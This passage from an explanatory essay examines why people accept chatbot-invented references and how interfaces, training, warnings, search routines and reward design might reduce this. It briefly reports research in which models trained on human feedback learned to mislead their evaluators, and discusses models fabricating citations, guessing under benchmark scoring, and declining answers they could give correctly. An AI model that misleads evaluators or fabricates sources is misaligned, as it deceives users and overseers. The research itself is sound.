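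*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured this problem more directly, in a preregistered experiment comparing four ways of presenting advice from an AI that used several kinds of data. The displays changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they distinguished right advice from wrong. A second opinion about a missing article would be more useful if it came with something the student could check, such as a scan of the contents page.

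### Asking for a judgement first

An interface can also withhold the AI's answer until the user has given their own. This approach, known as cognitive forcing, is meant to get people to think about the question first, so that they are less likely to adopt the AI's answer automatically. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes it among the methods that encourage users to consider the evidence for themselves.

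In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people make decisions about food with an AI's help. Designs that forced people to think, including one that made them decide before seeing the AI's advice, reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

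More recent experiments don't isolate the effect of answering before seeing the AI's answer. Everyone in *More Isn't Always Better* answered first, as did the doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues, so neither study had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first.

The student can't form an independent opinion about whether an obscure article exists, and asking her to commit to one might make her defend it. It would be better to ask how likely she is to find the article in this search if it exists. Suppose she answers 80 percent before searching and then finds nothing. The interface could remind her of that answer and calculate that her belief that the article exists should fall from 90 to 64 percent. She could still decide that the journal was never digitised, but she would have to admit that she had not expected this to be a problem.

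Nobody seems to have tested this prompt. It would add a question to every search, and many people would probably click through it without thinking. Her estimate could also be badly wrong, so a checker that knows the journal's real coverage should show it to her after she guesses.

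## Training people and training models

A better interface helps the student only while she is using it. She could also learn to interpret a search that finds nothing herself, and developers could train chatbots to invent fewer articles.

### Practising with an aid that fails

In the space-capsule experiments, people who had seen the aid fail once were much less likely to follow a later wrong diagnosis. Manzey's laboratory in Berlin also tested failures as a training method. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper. Some trainees practised with an aid that sometimes gave a wrong diagnosis, while the others were only told that it might. Afterwards, the first group checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. But when the aid reported no fault, they looked at the capsule's readings no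 more often than the others did.

Bahner and colleagues then tried the reverse with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for not following instructions. Everyone learned to diagnose faults by hand and heard that the aid could fail. During practice, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the rest. The trainees wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback after each round, so those whose aid failed could not overlook it.

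In the test, the aid missed two faults and misdiagnosed the last fault. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80 percent overlooked the first missed fault, compared with 18.2 percent of those who had experienced failures. For the second missed fault, the figures were 22.2 and 18.2 percent. The students who had only heard about failures seem to have learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the warning. However, there were so few students that each percentage depends on a handful of people.

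The training did not protect students from the wrong diagnosis. About 74 percent followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who had learned that the aid could miss a fault didn't check its diagnoses any more carefully. Those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 49 percent of the readings they needed to check the aid's earlier diagnoses, compared with 89 percent among those who rejected it.

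Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function an aid has. If the same is true of chatbots, a student who has caught one making an arithmetic mistake won't necessarily be more careful with its references. She may need to practise searching for invented references, find nothing, and then learn that they were invented. The last step is probably essential, because without it she could explain away the failed searches in the lesson as she does at home. These ideas about chatbots are inferred from work on alarms and valves, and they need a direct test.

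The exercise should also include real articles that are hard to find. Suppose a chatbot gives the student 100 references, 10 of them invented, and her search misses 27.5 percent of real articles, as before. She will fail to find the 10 invented articles and about 25 real ones. If the lesson taught her that any article she can't find is fake, she will throw out the real ones too.

The benefits of training may be limited. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions." This is compatible with Manzey's experiments if we take "prevented" literally, since an early failure made errors rarer without eliminating them. In the experiment with missed alarms, students practised with the aid and took the test on the same day, so it can't show whether the effect lasts for months.

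### Telling people that the system makes mistakes

A warning is much easier to give than a training session. *Check the box!* (2023), by Kupfer and colleagues at the University of Graz, tested two kinds of warning on 93 people, mostly psychology students, who acted as recruiters. A dashboard rated ten applicants for each of two jobs, and participants chose the best five. The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. Two applicants had high ratings despite lacking an essential requirement, and one had a low rating because the dashboard had not recognised an academic title.

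Participants received one of three sets of instructions, assigned at random. The control group read only an explanation of how the dashboard worked. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all the relevant information. The third group read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

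The warning about errors led to some extra checking. In the first task, the warned group opened an average of 15.2 pages of detail about applicants' backgrounds, compared with 8.3 in the control group. In the second task, the groups no longer differed significantly in how many of those pages they opened. The warned group did open more transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, but the transcripts could not reveal the planted errors.

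The extra checking did not improve their choices. In the first task, the warned group picked an average of 4.39 of the five best applicants and the control group picked 4.10. In the second, the averages were 4.39 and 4.46. Neither difference was significant. Yet the warned group rated their own decisions higher, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72. The task was easy and left little room to improve, so a harder one might have shown a benefit. Still, the result suggests that a warning can make people feel they have checked well without making them better at checking.

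Telling people about their responsibility had no detectable effect on their checking or choices. Kupfer and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Skitka's group in which people made fewer errors when they were responsible for their overall performance. One explanation they offer is that people in a laboratory already expect someone to judge them, so the reminder added little.

Even the familiar warning under a chatbot's text box may have no effect. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students read an argument for the other that they believed came from ChatGPT. Those who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9 percent of the time, compared with 15.3 percent for those who did not. The students were already reluctant to follow the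 advice, so the warning had little room to reduce switching. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out that the warning halved or doubled the odds of switching.

More specific information looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe work by Cabrera and colleagues in which reading about where an AI system tended to fail helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. The student might read that chatbots most often invent references to obscure work, and that an invented reference can have a plausible author, journal and page range. She would then know that these details were no reason to blame her search when she couldn't find a reference.

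### What AI lessons have changed

Trials of AI-literacy teaching seldom measure whether people check answers against outside sources. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Of these, 76 attended a two-hour workshop two days before working on science problems with a chatbot. The workshop covered how language models work and fail, and how to judge and follow up their answers. The other 40 did the problems without the workshop. For each problem, the researchers suggested a question to ask the chatbot, but half of these suggestions left out information it needed.

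Pupils who attended the workshop accepted the incomplete suggestions 51.5 percent of the time, compared with 66.7 percent for pupils who didn't. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 27.9 percent for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's response was correct, and their final answers were modestly better. The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, not at random, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. Other differences between the groups may therefore have contributed to these results.

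This is encouraging evidence that a short lesson can change how people use a chatbot. But the workshop did not teach pupils to check facts elsewhere, and the study did not measure whether they did. Follow-up questions work well for improving an incomplete answer, but they are a poor way to find out whether an article exists, because the chatbot may wrongly confirm an article it invented.

AI errors can still mislead people after much longer courses. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI-literacy programme. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct ones. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial didn't measure how much it helped, and physicians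 without it might have done worse.

*Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues), another randomised trial, tested an animation and a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. Its main outcome was whether 592 Australian adults intended to ask such questions. That intention matters for safety, but someone can decide to ask fewer questions without learning how to check the answers.

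Lessons can also make people more suspicious in general without making them better at spotting errors. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which information about sources increased general scepticism towards AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. A student who reacted this way might trust the chatbot less and still believe in the 1994 article.

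General suspicion of a chatbot can lead people to reject its correct answers. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT for a quiz. In 46 of them (14.6 percent), students ignored a correct suggestion and gave a wrong answer. In only 13 did they follow an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer. Part of the difference may be that ChatGPT made more correct suggestions than incorrect ones, and the study did not test lessons about AI. But the 46 cases are a reason for trials of such lessons to also measure how often people reject correct answers.

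### A rule for an empty search

People could also learn a fixed routine for when they can't find something. Eddie Kristan, the librarian whose readers were asking for invented books, described his to 404 Media. He searches his own library's catalogue for the title, then WorldCat. If neither has it, he starts to get suspicious. He may then find that the title comes from a self-publishing platform, or the reader may tell him it came from a chatbot.

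How suspicious he is depends on the kind of item. WorldCat may not list zines, broadcasts or other ephemeral items, so he has little reason to doubt one that is missing. He has much more reason to doubt a missing item that is presented as an ordinary book.

The source of the title also matters. After a search that finds nothing, Kristan should be more confident that a title is real if it came from a carefully edited bibliography than if it came from a chatbot. He often learns the source last, but a user who already knows it can take it into account from the start.

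A fixed order makes it harder to blame the search because the user has to decide in advance which places are good enough. If she chooses WorldCat because it lists nearly all ordinary books, she can't easily dismiss its coverage as poor when she finds nothing there. Without a plan, she can always think of another database that might have the book, and each empty result becomes a reason to keep looking instead of a reason to doubt the title. With a set stopping point, she can weigh the empty results together and judge how strong the evidence is from the coverage of everything she searched.

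She also needs to decide what she will do when she stops. The routine can't prove that an item is invented, so a sensible rule would be not to cite the item until someone has confirmed it. For the physiotherapy student, it might look like this:

1. Look up the cited volume and page in the journal's list of contents.
2. If she can't find the contents, search a union catalogue, which combines the holdings of many libraries, to see whether the journal exists and who holds that volume.
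3. Ask where the reference came from. If the only source is a chatbot, leave the article out of the essay and send the reference to a librarian.

She can stop searching without claiming to know whether the article exists. She also doesn't have to blame either herself or the chatbot, which may make it easier to stop. But Kristan's routine is one experienced librarian's habit, and he knows far better than most students what WorldCat is likely to hold. A trial would have to compare users who learn the routine with users who search as they like, and measure how many real items each group rejects and how many invented ones it accepts.

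### Scoring that discourages guessing

The number of invented references that users have to catch depends partly on how developers score their models. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination. They argue that such scoring rewards guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues later published a version of this argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

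They propose that each question should state a confidence target, *t*. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *q* of being right, the average score for answering is:

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

The average score for answering is above zero only if *q* is greater than *t*, so the model does best by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the target. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with a 30 percent chance of being right would lose six points on average by guessing, so it should decline. Some school examinations, including older versions of the American SAT, penalized wrong answers for the same reason.

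Kalai and colleagues want the major benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because developers who train models to decline to answer will otherwise fall in the rankings. Artificial Analysis already uses something similar in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its score adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and gives zero for refusals.

### Training a model to decline

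Developers can use the same scoring as a reward during training, but the first attempt to train one model for many confidence targets failed. He, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that the model hallucinated about as often whatever target the prompt gave. They traced much of the problem to a standard step in the training method.

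The method generates several responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose a model gives four responses, two refusals that score 0 and two wrong answers that score −1. The refusals end up with +1 and the wrong answers with −1. If the penalty is nine points instead, the standard deviation grows in proportion, so the results are still +1 and −1 and the model gets the same signal from a severe penalty as from a mild one. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so the target had little influence on what the model learned.

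He and colleagues removed the division. Very large penalties could then dominate the training, so they scaled down the rewards and penalties for high targets as training went on. They scaled both by the same factor for a given target, so this did not change when the model should answer.

They tested the method on two open Qwen models, using eight benchmarks. When the requested accuracy rose from 10 to 90 percent, the share of questions the smaller model declined rose from about 19 to about 49 percent. The average accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68 to 81 percent, still short of the 90 percent requested.

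The method worked less well on questions that resemble a request for an obscure article. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual recall, the larger model got 8.3 percent of questions right when it had to answer them all. The method improved its overall score, which suggests that it declined more of these questions. But across the different targets, the answers it chose to give still fell short of the target accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points, the same as with ordinary training. A student who asked this model for references it was 90 percent sure of would therefore be wrong to start with a belief of 0.90.

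A model can also decline too often. *CalibraRL* (2026) examines models that answer from retrieved documents. The tested model sometimes declined questions that it answered correctly on most other attempts. Its confidence also differed from its accuracy by about 32 percentage points on average, and many of its wrong answers came with confidence above 80 percent. A reward based only on correctness gives hesitant and confident mistakes the same score. *CalibraRL* instead penalises the gap between confidence and correctness, and adjusts the reward for declining based on how well the model usually does on that question.

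Commercial models can now decline much more reliably. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, 4 percent. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79 percent. A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8 percent, probably because it declines most questions. The test measures factual answers, and models may invent references at a different rate.

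### Training on human approval

Models may also produce convincing falsehoods because people reward them. Much of the training that turned text predictors into chatbots used human ratings of their answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the automatic reward models trained on their ratings favor the same kind of answer. Wen and colleagues found in 2024, as Naboulsi recounts, that models trained on human feedback learned to mislead their evaluators, although nobody had trained them to.

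In 2026, Naboulsi tested whether invented citations arise in a similar way by comparing open models before and after the training that makes them assistants. The share of all answers that contained fabricated citations rose from 4.8 to 56.7 percent. Naboulsi also trained a simple automatic judge on superficial features of citations, without data on whether the cited works existed. The judge rated the assistants' answers higher 86 percent of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A developer who used such a judge to train a model would be rewarding it for citing more, whether or not the citations were real.

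But one of Naboulsi's main predictions failed. He expected that if rewards had taught the models to fabricate, the increase would be largest on questions where fabrication was most tempting, and it was not. The models may simply have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to supply references they did not have. Settling this would require training models that differ only in their rewards.

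*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) offers some support for the simpler explanation. It checked 69,557 citations from ten commercial models and found that the fabricated ones came in response to requests for references. In 3,030 responses to prompts that did not ask for references, the models gave no formal citations. Accuracy also varied between developers, which the paper attributes to their different training choices. Developers don't publish most of those choices, so outsiders can't tell which ones affected accuracy.

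Many developers now also train models using automatic checks of whether an answer is correct. A persuasive tone can't influence these checks, which removes one reason for a model to sound convincing when it is wrong. But a check that gives no credit for declining to answer still rewards guessing.

### Training a model to take an answer back

A model that has learned when to decline may still defend an invented reference once it has given one. Yang and Jia found that small models seldom took back their wrong answers, but did so more often after further training on examples. The examples have to include correct answers that the model should stand by, or it could learn to apologise whenever a user doubts an answer.

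Confidence targets could in principle help here too. When the student reports that she can't find the article, the model could earn a point for standing by a real article, lose nine for standing by an invented one, and get zero for saying it can't confirm the reference. It would then score best by standing by the article only if it was more than 90 percent likely to be real. He and colleagues trained models only to decide whether to answer in the first place, so this use of their method still needs testing.

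The wording of the reply would also matter. "I can't confirm that this article exists, and I may have made it up" gives the student a reason to doubt the reference, while "The journal may not be available online" gives her a way to explain away the empty search. Neither reply claims that the article is real, but a developer who scored them equally would miss the difference that matters most to her.

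### Fewer fabrications, less practice

If models fabricate less, users will get less practice at recognising fabrications. If a chatbot invents 10 percent of its references, about 29 percent of the articles the student can't find will be invented. If it invents 1 percent, the figure falls to about 3.5 percent. She will then usually be right to blame her search, and each time a librarian finds the missing article, she will have more reason to blame it again. When she is given an invented reference, she may be less prepared for it than someone who uses a worse chatbot.

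*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described a similar problem in industrial plants. An operator usually has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, and so needs more skill than average. The capsule experiments suggest the same risk for people who rarely see an aid fail.

This is not a good reason to prefer a chatbot that fabricates more. Even if users of the first chatbot learn to catch 80 percent of its false references, two in every 100 references will still be false and get past them. With the second chatbot, at most one in 100 can get through, even if users catch none. However, the second chatbot's fabrications may each do more harm because users will trust them more.

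Users could instead practice with exercises. Kupfer and colleagues suggest deliberately programming errors into decision aids and pointing them out when people miss them. With a chatbot, planting errors in a separate exercise would be safer than planting them in ordinary answers, because a false reference could end up in someone's essay before the correction arrived.
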